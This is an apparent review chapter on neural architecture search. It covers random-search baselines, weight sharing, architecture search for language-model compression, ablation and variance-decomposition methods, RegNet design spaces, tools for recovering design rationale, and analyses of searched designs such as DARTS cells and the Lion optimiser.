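Even when scores vary widely, search can beat chance only if similar designs score similarly. Otherwise, the results so far don't help the program choose what to try next. The program must also be allowed to change the parts of the design that affect the score. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, language models designed search spaces around networks for a fluid-flow problem. In one space, every option for the central layers mixed channels in the same way, and search did not improve the network. Another space included a lighter alternative, which the search program selected, and the network improved.

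### Evolution, reinforcement learning and 20,000 random draws

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) compared random search with reinforcement learning and evolution in a space of cells much like the DARTS one. In reinforcement learning, a controller network proposes designs and receives a reward for accurate ones. Evolution starts with a population of 100 random designs. At each step, the program picks 25 designs from the population at random, copies the most accurate one with a small random change, trains the copy and discards the oldest design in the population.

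Real and colleagues think that discarding designs by age protects against lucky scores, because a design that did well once by luck soon leaves the population, and its line survives only if its copies also do well when trained afresh. They found support for this in a toy problem whose only difficulty was a noisy score.

Each method had five runs of 20,000 networks, all using the same code for building, training and testing. Each candidate network was small and trained with its own weights for 25 epochs. A run used 450 GPUs for about a week, so the 15 runs took over a million GPU hours. The 20 best designs from each run were then enlarged and trained for 600 epochs.

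Real and colleagues found that both evolution and reinforcement learning beat random search. The two methods reached similar final accuracy, but evolution was ahead early on and its designs needed less computation to run. The researchers plot the advantage over random search but don't quantify it. They acknowledge that random search might produce equally good networks if it ran for a very long time, and that some findings may hold only for the search spaces and datasets they used.

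Real and colleagues' search beat 20,000 random draws in a cell-based space, where later studies often found little difference. The most likely explanation is that their scores were better because they did not use weight sharing. Yu and colleagues' experiment with true accuracies supports this explanation. But few laboratories can run a comparison that takes a million GPU hours, so the practical question was whether a search with weight sharing could also beat random sampling.

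### TuNAS and three progressively larger spaces

Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, tested this with TuNAS, a weight-sharing program guided by reinforcement learning. They designed networks that had to run on mobile phones within a fixed time, and tested them on ImageNet, a much larger and harder image collection than CIFAR-10.

To keep the comparison fair, they discarded random designs whose estimated running time was more than a millisecond from the target. They trained all the networks with the same settings and repeated the whole TuNAS search five times in each space. The table gives accuracy in per cent on held-out images after 90 epochs.

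| Search space | Number of designs | One random design | Best of 50 | Best of 250 | TuNAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | about 10^21 | 74.1 ± 0.8 | 75.4 ± 0.2 | 75.6 | 76.3 ± 0.2 |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | about 10^28 | 72.1 ± 1.5 | 74.6 ± 0.3 | 74.8 | 76.4 ± 0.1 |
| MobileNetV3-like | about 10^43 | 71.7 ± 1.7 | 74.6 ± 0.3 | 74.9 | 76.6 ± 0.1 |

The results follow the pattern of the imaginary spaces. As the average design gets worse and the spread grows, TuNAS's lead over the best of 250 random designs rises from 0.7 to 1.7 points, though the last space has a stricter time limit, so its row is not fully comparable with the others. One TuNAS search takes about as much computation as training 15 to 30 random designs, so random search did worse here even with roughly 8 to 17 times the computation.

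The step from the first space to the second also makes it harder to assign credit for good designs. In the first space, people had fixed the number of channels in each layer at values close to those found by an earlier search that used more compute. In the enlarged second space, Bender and colleagues let the program choose these numbers. The average random design lost two points, while TuNAS lost nothing. So random designs did well in the first space partly because it already contained the results of a search.

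But Bender and colleagues also found that about half of the apparent advantage of MnasNet-B1, a searched network, over MobileNetV2, a hand-designed one, came from better training. When they retrained MobileNetV2, its test accuracy rose from the published 72.0% to 73.3%, while MnasNet-B1 stayed at 74.5%. This reduced MnasNet-B1's lead from 2.5 percentage points to 1.2.

TuNAS did not find anything much better than the best networks already known. In the largest space it scored 76.6%, against 76.5% for MobileNetV3, the existing network on which the space was modelled. It also needed careful engineering, such as switching on all the options at the start of training and then phasing them out, so that every shared weight was trained. Without this and a similar technique for channels, TuNAS scored 75.8% in the enlarged space, still a percentage point above the best of 250 random designs.

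Random search does far worse in a space with very few restrictions, such as einspace, where a grammar assembles networks from basic operations. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* cites einspace results for CIFARTile, a four-class task made from tiled photographs. Random search had an error of 69.10% after 1,000 evaluations, close to the 75% expected from guessing, while evolution reached 37.24% after 500. On a second task, Language, evolution had an error of 2.08%, compared with 12.99% for random search. On a third task, predicting the results of chess games, the difference was only 0.4 points. Evolution had an advantage in these comparisons because it started from networks that people had designed.

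Improving the search space helped even more. When a language model designed a search space for each task, random search reached 11.28% on CIFARTile and 0.46% on Language with 160 evaluations. A good search strategy helps a lot in a space full of bad designs, but removing those designs first often helps more.

### The checklist and the tables of results

By 2019 NAS researchers knew that their comparisons were weak. In *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, Lindauer and Hutter (2019) wrote that the quality of experiments in the field lagged behind other areas of machine learning, and they published a checklist. The paper's summary on AutoML.org lists 14 practices. Three concern releasing code, including not waiting until the code is clean, because "that time may never come". Eight concern comparisons, and include comparing against random search, running ablations,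 repeating experiments and evaluating all methods under the same protocol. The other three concern full reporting, including any tuning of settings and the time the whole process took.

In their checklist, Lindauer and Hutter ask researchers to use the same benchmarks, "not just the same datasets", so that the search space and training code match too. Bender and colleagues cite Lindauer and Hutter as their reason for repeating the entire search rather than retraining one finished design, which was the usual practice. But the checklist is voluntary, and Lindauer and Hutter accept that following every item won't always be feasible.

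Several of these practices need much less compute with tabular benchmarks. To build one, researchers train every design in a space and publish the results, so that a search program can look up a score instead of training a network. NAS-Bench-101, which Yu and colleagues used, was the first such benchmark and covers cells with at most seven nodes and nine connections. According to *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), it includes results from more than five million trained models, with three training runs per network at each of four lengths from 4 to 108 epochs. Tabular benchmarks also remove differences between training protocols, as *FreeREA* (2022) points out, since every score comes from the same protocol.

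With a complete table, researchers can calculate exactly how a random search would do, as Yu and colleagues did for ten draws. The table also holds comparative evidence that few other searches record. For example, a reader can check whether a convolution in one of these cells should have been a pooling step by looking up the cell with that one change.

Weight-sharing programs could not run on the whole NAS-Bench-101 table because its cells have different numbers of nodes, as *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) explains. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) fixed this with a simpler cell in which each of six connections takes one of five operations. That gives 5^6 = 15,625 cells, but many are equivalent, leaving 6,466 distinct ones.

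Search methods soon run out of better designs to find in a space as small as NAS-Bench-201. *LM-Searcher* (2025) lists identical test accuracies for a method from 2022 and another from 2024, with 94.37% on CIFAR-10 and 73.51% on CIFAR-100. The two methods probably return the same cell, so final accuracy on these datasets can no longer distinguish them. It can still reveal failures, such as DARTS, which scores 54.30% on CIFAR-10.

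The more serious problem is that nobody can train all 10^43 designs in a space like the largest one Bender and colleagues used. Surrogate benchmarks avoid this by training a model to predict the accuracy of untested designs, but those predictions contain errors. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* criticises tabular benchmarks for confining most later NAS research to small convolutional cells for image classification. Tabular benchmarks made comparisons fairer, but mostly in spaces where the choice of search strategy can make little difference.

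### Searching for cheaper language models

Training a large language model from scratch costs too much to repeat for thousands of designs. In recent work, researchers therefore start from a trained model and search for a smaller or faster version. Much of this work comes from NVIDIA.

*Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama-3.1-70B, a model with 80 layers. In each layer, the program could choose among six versions of the attention part, which relates words to each other, and nine versions of the feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Some versions were smaller, and some left the part out. This gives 54 choices per layer and 54^80, or about 10^138, possible models.

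To avoid training whole candidate models, Bercovich and colleagues first trained each replacement part separately to imitate the part it would replace. They then put the replacements into the original model one at a time and measured how much its predictions changed. An optimisation program used these scores to choose the combination expected to change the predictions least while meeting the limits on speed and memory. Finally, they trained the assembled model as a whole to imitate the original. The result, Nemotron-51B, kept 98.4% of the original's benchmark accuracy and produced text up to 2.17 times as fast.

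One test compared the searched model with randomly built ones. Every model had the same speed limit and 10 billion tokens (word pieces) of final training, and accuracy combined scores from a knowledge test and a conversation test. The searched model kept 98.6% of the original's accuracy, while a random combination of the trained parts kept 86.6%. A "fully random" model, which started without trained weights, kept only 18.7%. That result is weak evidence about the layout, because the original architecture with random weights kept just 19.3%.

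The ablations test the search strategy and the search space separately. Before the final training, the searched model scored 78.39% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The score was 75.40% when the program could only keep or remove parts, and 70.74% when it had the full set of options but used a greedy strategy that settled one layer at a time. Here, weakening the strategy lowered the score more than restricting the options did. Yang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for DARTS cells.

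This is good evidence that the choice of layers matters in such a wide space. It does not show that Puzzle beats random search, because the random combination appears to be a single draw. The best of 50 or 250 random combinations would have scored higher, though a gap of 12 percentage points would be hard to close.

Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Jet-Nemotron*, used a method called PostNAS to decide which layers of a language model need full attention and which can use linear attention. The compute needed for full attention grows with the square of the text's length, and linear attention needs less. They trained one large network with both options in every layer, then searched it for the best places to keep full attention. The learned placement did significantly better on MMLU than the usual even spacing. Even spacing is a sensible baseline, but it is a single hand-made design and doesn't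 show how a typical placement performs. Scoring some random placements in the same network would have required no further training.

For other choices, Gu and colleagues hardly needed a search strategy, because there were so few options that they could test them all and keep the full comparison. They trained and compared five existing kinds of linear attention, then tried nine combinations of size and number of attention heads. Accuracy on mathematics ranged from 31.3% to 34.8% across the nine. The larger variants also had more parameters, which probably explains some of their advantage.

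Newer papers have adopted some of the repairs. *LLMForge* (2026), which searches for small language models, trains its four comparison models from scratch with the same settings as the searched ones. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* includes random search, ablations and ten repetitions of the full pipeline on six tasks. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a released model that a search program cut from 120 billion to 74 billion parameters. The report compares this model with the original and with other published models. It includes ablations for how the weights are compressed to two bits, but none that tests the searched layer sizes against uniform or random ones of the same total size.

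*AutoCompress* (Liang, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled test. Its program fits language models to particular graphics cards by choosing a size for each layer, searching spaces of about 10^42 and 10^52 designs. The paper compares this program with an older method, adapted to the same hardware limits and given the same final training. AutoCompress scores 6.57, 2.35 and 0.57 points higher on the three cards. However, the older method had to give every layer the same dimensions and could not remove layers. The gain may therefore come simply from allowing uneven layers, and a random uneven design might achieve much of it. For the card with the largest gain, Liang and colleagues screened six uniform candidates, training each on about 1.7 billion tokens. Screening six random uneven designs within the same limits would have taken about as much compute.

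## How can the reasons for a finished design be recovered?

Liang and colleagues did not compare AutoCompress with random uneven designs, but anyone with enough compute still can. Comparative evidence can usually be recovered this way, because people can run the experiments long after the search has ended. A mechanism is harder to find, but it too can come from later work. Experiments on a finished network cannot recover the record of choice, because they don't show which options a program rejected during the search.

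### Ablation and the order of removal

Suppose a network has two optional components, A and B. It scores 70 with neither, 74 with either one alone and 75 with both. Removing either component from the finished network lowers the score by only 1 point. In a standard ablation table, the two components would therefore seem to hardly matter, although together they raise the score by 5 points. Adding A to the bare network first raises the score by 4 points, and then adding B raises it by 1.

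Both measurements are correct. The loss of 1 point matters to someone deciding whether to remove A from the finished network, and the gain of 4 matters to someone whose network has neither component. A's contribution has no single value because it depends on whether B is already there. Banks face the same problem when they try to explain why two forecasts differ. According to *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), replacing the inputs one by one in a chosen order accounts for the whole difference, but a different order can materially change each input's share.

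The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, removes this dependence by averaging over every possible order. For n components, the share of component i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of the gain when i joins those before it.

Here there are two orders. A gains 4 points when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so its share is the average, (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. B's share is also 2.5, and the two shares add up to the full 5 points. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) lists four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies together: the shares add up to the total, components with equal contributions get equal shares, a component that never changes the score gets zero, and the shares for a sum of two scores are the sums of the separate shares.

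However, no single change the engineer could make has an effect of 2.5. The table compares the example with three imaginary networks that have the same Shapley values. The last column is the score with both components, minus the two scores with only one, plus the score with neither. It is zero when the effect of adding both components equals the sum of their separate effects.

| | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Cost of removing A | Shapley value of A | Interaction |
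|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 70 | 74 | 74 | 75 | 1 | 2.5 | −3 |
| Independent effects | 70 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 75 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 70 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 | 2.5 | −5 |
| Both are needed | 70 | 70 | 70 | 75 | 5 | 2.5 | +5 |

An engineer could delete A from the third network without lowering the score, but deleting it from the fourth would lose the whole gain. The Shapley value does not show this difference, so the four scores are worth publishing along with any average. A strongly negative interaction is also a clue to the mechanism, since it suggests that A and B do the same job.

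Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because n components have 2ⁿ combinations. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of agent scaffolding, the code around a language model that lets it act as an agent. It found 183 cases in which a component helped more when added to a larger set than to a smaller one, contrary to the rule of diminishing returns. Adding the best-looking component at each step is therefore unreliable, since a component that looks useless by itself may help once others are present. The interference between components also reversed between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, so the results for one model may not apply to another.

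*HyperSHAP* (2025) applies the idea to tuned settings. It compares the winning configuration with a default by considering every subset of the settings that differ. The same approach would suit code evolution, where separating the effects of five changes made in one rewrite would take 32 programs. But the 16 operations in a pair of DARTS cells give 65,536 combinations, not counting repeat runs with different seeds.

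The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the removed component. If the learning rate was tuned with component A in place, some of the drop in performance after removing A may come from settings that no longer fit. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) adds that ablation lacks a solid theoretical basis for comparing importance across datasets or models. A careful ablation gives comparative evidence about one design under one training protocol.

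### Variance decomposition over many trials

The logs of an automated search record hundreds of trial designs, which can show how a choice performs in general. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, point out that changing one setting at a time shows its effect only for one fixed combination of the others. They used functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which splits the variation in scores into parts for each setting and each combination of settings. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) describes functional ANOVA as a standard tool for analysing automated machine learning after the fact.

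For A and B, the four scores average 73.25. Designs with A average 74.5 and designs without it average 72, so the main effect of A is 1.25 points either side of the mean. The variance due to A is 1.25², or about 1.56, and B's is the same. These two effects predict 70.75 for the network with neither component, which is 0.75 too high, and the other three predictions are also off by 0.75. This remainder is the interaction, with a variance of 0.75², or about 0.56. The total variance is about 3.69, of which A and B each account for 42% and their interaction for 15%.

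A real log covers only a small fraction of the combinations, so Hutter and colleagues train a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict the score from the settings, and calculate the averages from its predictions. They checked this on a program that finds topics in text, for which somebody had measured all 288 combinations of three settings. A forest trained on 100 of these, chosen at random, gave averages close to the true ones. Batch size accounted for 65% of the variation in perplexity, and its interaction with a setting that controls how fast the program forgets old information accounted for another 18%. The forgetting rate mattered much more when batches were small, which no plot of a single setting could have shown.

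The settings don't have to be numbers. *Quantifying Individual and Joint Module Impact in Modular Optimization Frameworks* (2024) treats each module of an optimisation algorithm as a setting and the module's available versions as the setting's values.

In one case, the analysis helped explain why a setting worked. SPEAR is a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, and one of its settings determines which variable it tries next. On formulas from software verification, trying variables in the order they were created was clearly the best of 20 options, and the reverse order was among the worst. SPEAR's developer had not known which of the two would do better. The result helped him realise that the procedure for turning software into formulas creates the important variables first. If this explanation is correct, shuffling the variables before running SPEAR should remove the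 advantage.

However, a setting may explain a large share of the variance only because some of its values are disastrous. For CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program, single settings explained 55% of the variation on one set of problems, but only 5% of the variation among configurations that beat the default. The settings that mattered most overall were best left at their default values. Hutter and colleagues handle this by treating every score below a chosen standard as equal to it, so that only differences among the better designs remain.

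The shares also don't show which way an effect goes. In the imaginary networks above, the interaction accounts for a third of the variance both when either component is enough and when both are needed. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization* similarly criticizes importance scores because they generally don't show whether to raise or lower a setting. Plots of the averages help show this. A setting that the search never varied gets no share, however much it matters. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) also notes that functional ANOVA works on the results of one search on one dataset.

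Some logs also contain few trials. In one of Hutter and colleagues' tests, a search over 768 settings produced only 99 trials on CIFAR-10. The forest showed that the type of model mattered most, explaining 53% of the variance, but 99 trials give little information about the other 767 settings. Searches also tend to concentrate on promising regions, so the forest's predictions for other regions are based on little data.

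### Comparing populations of designs

A winning network has many features by accident. One way to separate these from the useful ones is to compare groups of networks that differ in a single rule. *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* (2019) compares each group's full distribution of errors, F(e), which is the share of networks with an error below e. It doesn't compare only the best network in each group, because a larger group's best network will probably have a lower error even when both groups come from the same design space.

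Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, used this method to look for rules of network design. They started with image networks made of four stages, each with its own number of blocks, width (number of channels), bottleneck ratio (how much a block narrows in the middle) and group width (how many channels a convolution processes together). That gives 16 choices and about 10^18 designs. They sampled 500 networks that needed similar amounts of computation and trained each on ImageNet for ten epochs. Because the networks were small and the training was short, training 100 of them took about as much computation as fully training one standard network.

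They then looked for patterns, wrote each one down as a constraint, drew 500 new networks that obeyed it, and compared the error distributions.

| Constraint added | Designs left | Effect on the errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 × 10^18 | |
| Same bottleneck ratio in every stage | 6.8 × 10^16 | Practically none |
| Same group width in every stage | 3.2 × 10^14 | Practically none |
| Width never shrinks from one stage to the next | 1.3 × 10^13 | Much better |
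| Number of blocks never shrinks from one stage to the next | 5.5 × 10^11 | Better |
| Widths follow a straight line, rounded into steps | 3.0 × 10^8 | Better on average, with the best networks kept |

The last constraint came from plotting the 20 best networks together. Individual networks varied a good deal, but as a group their widths followed the line 48 × (j + 1), where j is the block's position counting from zero. The general rule is

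uⱼ = w₀ + wₐ × j,

where w₀ is the starting width and wₐ the slope. A further number sets how far the width jumps from one step to the next. Radosavovic and colleagues call the resulting family RegNet. It has six free choices instead of 16, and about 32 random draws are likely to include a good network.

The steps that changed nothing are as useful for recovering the reasons for a design as the ones that helped. If a search returned a network with a different bottleneck ratio in each stage, an engineer might spend weeks looking for the reason. The comparison suggests that there probably isn't one, at least for accuracy. Ablating that one network would show this less clearly, because its other features might happen to depend on those ratios.

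Radosavovic and colleagues found their rule using small networks trained for ten epochs, and it might not have held elsewhere, so they repeated the comparison with larger networks, longer training, a fifth stage and other kinds of block. RegNet did better than the less constrained families every time. Some of the findings contradicted common practice. The best networks had about 20 blocks at every level of computation, whereas designers usually added depth as they scaled up. The best bottleneck ratio was 1, which means no bottleneck.

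They also retrained EfficientNet, a family of networks that came partly from automated search, under the same plain protocol as their own networks. EfficientNet-B5, one of the larger versions, had an error of 21.5%, up from the published 16.7%. A RegNet that needed somewhat less computation had an error of 20.1%. EfficientNet still did better at the smallest sizes. So a one-line design rule did about as well as a searched design, and it came with the comparisons that supported it.

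RegNet does not explain why its design rules work. People can use the rule that widths should grow linearly without an explanation, but it is then hard to predict which new kinds of network will break it. The method also relied on people to spot the patterns, and it needs a design space with a manageable number of parameters. It is not obvious how to draw 500 comparable samples from the space of all programs that a language model might write.

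### Taking the trained system apart

Reverse engineering means studying a finished system to find the mechanism inside it. A researcher proposes what a component does, predicts what should happen if it is changed, then changes it and checks. Wang and colleagues' layer-swapping test worked this way. For an algorithm found by search, such as the optimiser Lion, researchers study a short update rule, so they can use mathematics as well as experiments.

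This works even when every log is gone, but it can't show how the program chose the design, because the trained weights would be the same whether it had considered two alternatives or two thousand. It can also find a component that computes something recognisable but makes no difference to the score because the rest of the network could supply the same thing, as in the imaginary network where either A or B was enough. A proposed mechanism therefore still needs an ablation. Training with another seed can produce different weights, so a mechanism found in one copy should be checked in several.

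### Running the search again

Rerunning a search exactly rebuilds a lost record of its choices, and running it with new seeds shows whether it keeps making the same choice. Suppose a program picks one of seven operations for a certain place in a cell. If it had no preference, a particular operation would have about a 6 in a million chance of turning up in at least eight of ten runs, so eight appearances would be strong evidence of a preference.

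A search may keep choosing the same operation because the search itself is faulty. In Yu and colleagues' tests, for example, ENAS kept returning the same below-average cell. Researchers therefore still need to compare a recurring operation with its alternatives.

Rerunning a search with new seeds also leaves the search space unchanged, and the conclusion may depend on that space. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, repeated a well-known comparison of training algorithms on CIFAR-10. When they tuned only the learning rate, simpler methods beat Adam, a popular algorithm that adapts its step size for each weight. The difference disappeared when they also tuned ε, another of Adam's settings. Rerunning the first search would have kept confirming the wrong conclusion, even if the results were statistically significant.

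Reruns are harder when a language model writes the candidates. The provider may have withdrawn or changed the model, and a fixed seed in the researcher's own code doesn't control a hosted model's output. The saved text of each candidate is then the only record.

### Recovering reasons from software records

When people or agents write about a design as they work, some of the reasons survive in their documents. Sun and colleagues counted the recorded reasons for code changes and looked at where developers had written them. For one change to OkHttp, a Java library for web requests, the commit message mentions dropping support for a network protocol feature called ALPN but doesn't explain why. A code comment mentions a concurrency bug in Android 4.4, and a bug report describes the resulting crashes and the workarounds that developers considered. In the whole sample, most sentences about alternatives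 came from bug reports and none came from commit messages.

Only about one in ten of the 2,602 relevant sentences contained any rationale, and finding and summarising them took about 83 hours of work. Sun and colleagues therefore built Argus, a program that uses a language model to do this work. Argus collects the documents linked to a change, labels the sentences that express a goal, a need or an alternative, and then summarises each group. It runs the labelling step three times and takes a majority vote. Sun and colleagues developed the prompts on 13 changes and tested Argus on the other 50.

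| | Share of true sentences found | Share of labelled sentences that were correct | Coverage of the summary (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 95.5% | 76.6% | 4.5 |
| Need | 91.1% | 39.2% | 3.5 |
| Alternatives | 80.0% | 15.4% | 2.1 |

Argus found eight of the ten sentences about alternatives but wrongly labelled 44 others as describing alternatives. As a result, it wrote summaries of alternatives for nine changes whose documents recorded none. Only five of the 50 changes had any. It also supplied a need for nine changes without a recorded one. These summaries were based on text in the documents. One mislabelled sentence described a workaround for the OkHttp crash that the application already included, according to a later comment in the same discussion. Another described the solution that the developers adopted, which Argus labelled as a rejected alternative.

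Argus runs on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. With the same prompt, GPT-5.2 found as many true sentences overall but mislabelled more, and Sun and colleagues suggest that a stronger model may read reasons into text that doesn't contain them. Rewriting the prompt for GPT-5.2 removed most of the difference. Newer models may well label sentences better, but they can't find alternatives that nobody wrote down. Twelve Java programmers who tried the summaries found them useful, but they didn't know the changes being described, so they would have had difficulty noticing a wrong reason.

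In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) tried to recover design documents from code. Their program maps the dependencies between parts of the code, adds files such as the README, and has a language model write three documents describing the software: what its users wanted, its requirements, and its architecture. They prepared 10,764 projects. On a sample of 1,000, another language model graded the documents written by three different models. Average marks were 3.9 to 4.1 out of 5 for clarity but only 2.1 to 3.0 for correctness. Sas and colleagues treat the marks as relative, since nobody calibrated the grader against people. Still, a clear but incorrect document could mislead someone looking for the reasons behind a design.

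They then had a coding agent rebuild 29 Python libraries from these documents. The agent always received the statement of intent, a list of the names the tests would use, and 30% of the tests. In half of the runs, it also received the requirements and architecture. The rebuilt libraries passed 33.7% of the hidden tests without these extra documents and 35.8% with them, a difference well within chance. About 69% of the runs used up all their allotted steps, which may have lowered both groups' scores.

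The extra documents did change how the agent organised the code. Sas and colleagues compared the rebuilt modules with the original ones, leaving out those named in the list. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average rose from 0.54 to 0.63, and 17 of 24 libraries moved closer to the original. The recovered documents held information about how the software was structured, but they did not show why its authors had structured it that way or whether another arrangement would have been worse. Sas and colleagues state that the original intent can't be recovered, so they judged the intent documents only by what the code supports.

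### Why a plausible reason may not be the real one

Different reasons can lead to the same code. Suppose R₁ and R₂ are two possible reasons for a choice. By Bayes' rule,

P(R₁ | code) / P(R₂ | code) = [P(code | R₁) / P(code | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)].

If both reasons would have led to the same code, the fraction in the first brackets is 1, and reading the code doesn't favour either one. The reader, or the language model, then picks whichever reason is more common in general.

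The DARTS cell shows how reconstructing reasons from code can go wrong. Each node keeps two connections because Liu and colleagues wanted their cells to be comparable with earlier ones. Someone working only from the code would probably write that two connections balance accuracy and computation, which is sensible but wrong. If the paper were lost, studying the cell would not reveal the real reason.

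A reconstructed reason can still be useful if people treat it as a hypothesis. An engineer can train cells with one, two and three connections per node to test whether two is a good balance. If it is, that justifies keeping two connections, however they were chosen. But it would be wrong to enter the result in the record of choice, because later readers might then believe that the designers had compared the options when they had not.

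### What has to be saved at the time

Cooper and colleagues define a log as a record of all the choices and measurements made during a search, with everything needed to reproduce the search. That includes the code, the seed, the search's settings and all the results. For a language-model system, the log should also include the model's version, the prompts and the text of each candidate.

Once failed trials are deleted, the only way to get their results back is to run them again. Functional ANOVA needs bad designs as well as good ones, and readers need to know how many candidates the winner beat. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the danger of selective records with an imaginary demon that can run searches with any settings and erase some of the logs before anyone sees them. A researcher who deletes disappointing runs to save disk space can mislead readers in the same way without meaning to.

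Rejected options need to be recorded even if nobody tested them. A finished program contains no trace of an idea that its designer dropped after a minute's thought, and the findings of Sun and colleagues show that developers rarely write such ideas down. McCall's students stopped recording their reasons once they began to draw. An automated research system can log every option it considers without interrupting its work, but this shifts the effort to whoever has to read the log.

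Agents should record their predictions before they see the results. Suppose an agent predicts before an ablation that removing component A will lower the score by at least 3 points. In the worked example the score drops by only 1, so the prediction fails, and the failure is evidence of A's overlap with B. An agent that writes its explanation afterwards can call A "a useful refinement", which would fit almost any result. If no prediction was recorded, researchers can still make predictions about new experiments, but they can't establish what anyone expected from the old ones.

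*Abductive Vibe Coding* (Murphy, Babikian and Chechik, 2026) proposes that coding agents attach a rationale to their code that others can check. Agents' explanations are often unreliable, and the proposal treats the agent as entirely untrustworthy. The rationale is a tree of claims. The top claim is that the code is an adequate solution, and the agent breaks this into smaller claims until each looks specific enough to verify. Software then checks whether the smaller claims imply the larger ones and tests whichever of the smallest claims it can. The user receives a list of everything that failed or couldn't be checked, and the code is adequate if every item on the list is true.

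Their example is a program that flags suspicious bank accounts. Software can confirm that a higher risk score never leads to a milder decision, but the user has to judge whether a transfer to a high-risk country deserves 6 points when the threshold for flagging an account is 8. In a machine learning project, one of the smallest claims could be that removing a component lowers accuracy by at least half a point over five seeds, which a program could test.

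The proposal is at an early stage, and Murphy and colleagues present no trial with users. It also covers only part of a rationale, since an adequate design may be worse than its alternatives and the tree has no place for rejected options. Their sample shows why the user's list matters. The request is for a whole-number risk score, but the agent's formal version of the requirement allows any real number, and the code returns a score rounded to two decimal places. The score passes a check against the formal version, so only a person who compares that version with the original request would find the mistake.

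## What have researchers found when they explained designs made by search?

Researchers who analyse designs made by search mostly find ideas that people had published years earlier, sometimes with one new element that is harder to explain. They have found this in networks, optimisers and learning rules produced by very different searches. Some of the explanations go much deeper than others. For one family of designs, there is now a recipe that anyone can use to build equally good ones. At the other extreme, the person who ran the search could not fully explain what it had produced.

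### Cells from architecture search

The best-explained designs are the cells in the DARTS search space. Ablations had already shown that many of their operations could be removed, but not what the remaining ones had in common. Wan and colleagues took the top 5% of the designs in NAS-Bench-301 and kept only the important operations. An operation counted as important if a model fitted to the benchmark predicted that replacing it would change accuracy by more than 0.1 points. They then used a program to find recurring patterns of connections. Residual links appeared in 98.5% of these designs, compared with about half of random ones.

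Successful designs can share a feature that does nothing, so Wan and colleagues tested the pattern by building new cells with it. In each cell, they used skip connections to link both inputs to the first node, allowed only separable convolutions (a type that needs less computation and was already common in hand-designed networks) elsewhere, and chose the rest at random. Two full-size networks made from these cells had errors of 2.27% and 2.29% on CIFAR-10, while nine published cells from search programs, retrained with the same settings, had errors between 2.27% and 2.92%. Two networks are a small sample, but Wan and colleagues also trained 30 smaller ones built the same way, and nearly all did about as well as the best searched designs.

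This is stronger evidence than an ablation, because it shows that the pattern is enough for a good score, at least within the usual DARTS framework. It came four years after DARTS and used all of NAS-Bench-301, although Wan and colleagues could reproduce most of their findings by training 200 networks.

An earlier study, *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Shu, Wang and Cai, 2019), explained why five well-known searches chose the cells they did. The cells were wide and shallow, with most nodes connected directly to the cell's inputs instead of forming a chain. When Shu and colleagues kept each cell's operations but rewired the connections at random, the narrower, deeper variants trained more slowly. Changing the operations while keeping the wiring hardly affected training speed.

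Their mathematical analysis of simplified cells without nonlinear functions suggests a mechanism. In a chain, the signal passes through several weight matrices in turn, so the effect of changing one matrix depends on the others. The limit on how abruptly the gradient can change is multiplied by the largest eigenvalue (roughly, the stretching factor) of every earlier matrix in the chain. If three earlier matrices each stretch by 1.5, the limit is 1.5³, or about 3.4, times as high. Training is slower and less stable when the gradient changes abruptly.

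Most search programs score candidates long before training is complete, which favours networks that learn quickly at the start. This explains why the searches chose wide, shallow cells, but such cells don't always end up more accurate. Shu and colleagues rewired the five published cells to make them as wide and shallow as possible. Error fell for all five on CIFAR-100, but rose for four of them on CIFAR-10 and for all five on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

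Other researchers used the finding to check whether a fix to DARTS had worked. *Stabilizing Differentiable Architecture Search via Perturbation-based Regularization* (2020) reports that its modified version of DARTS chose a narrower and deeper cell than the original, and treats this as a sign that the bias toward wide, shallow cells had shrunk.

### Lion

An optimiser is the rule that changes a network's weights during training. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) used evolution to search for a better one. The search started from AdamW, a very widely used optimiser, and inserted, deleted or altered one line of code at a time, drawing on 45 mathematical functions. It took about 3,000 processor-days. A separate random search of more than two million programs found nothing nearly as good as AdamW.

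The result, called Lion, has three steps:

c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here w is a weight, g is its current gradient, and m is the momentum, a running average of past gradients. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and λ sets the weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. The default values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99. The sign function keeps only the direction of c, so apart from weight decay every weight moves by the same amount, whether c is 0.003 or 30. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average for each weight instead of two.

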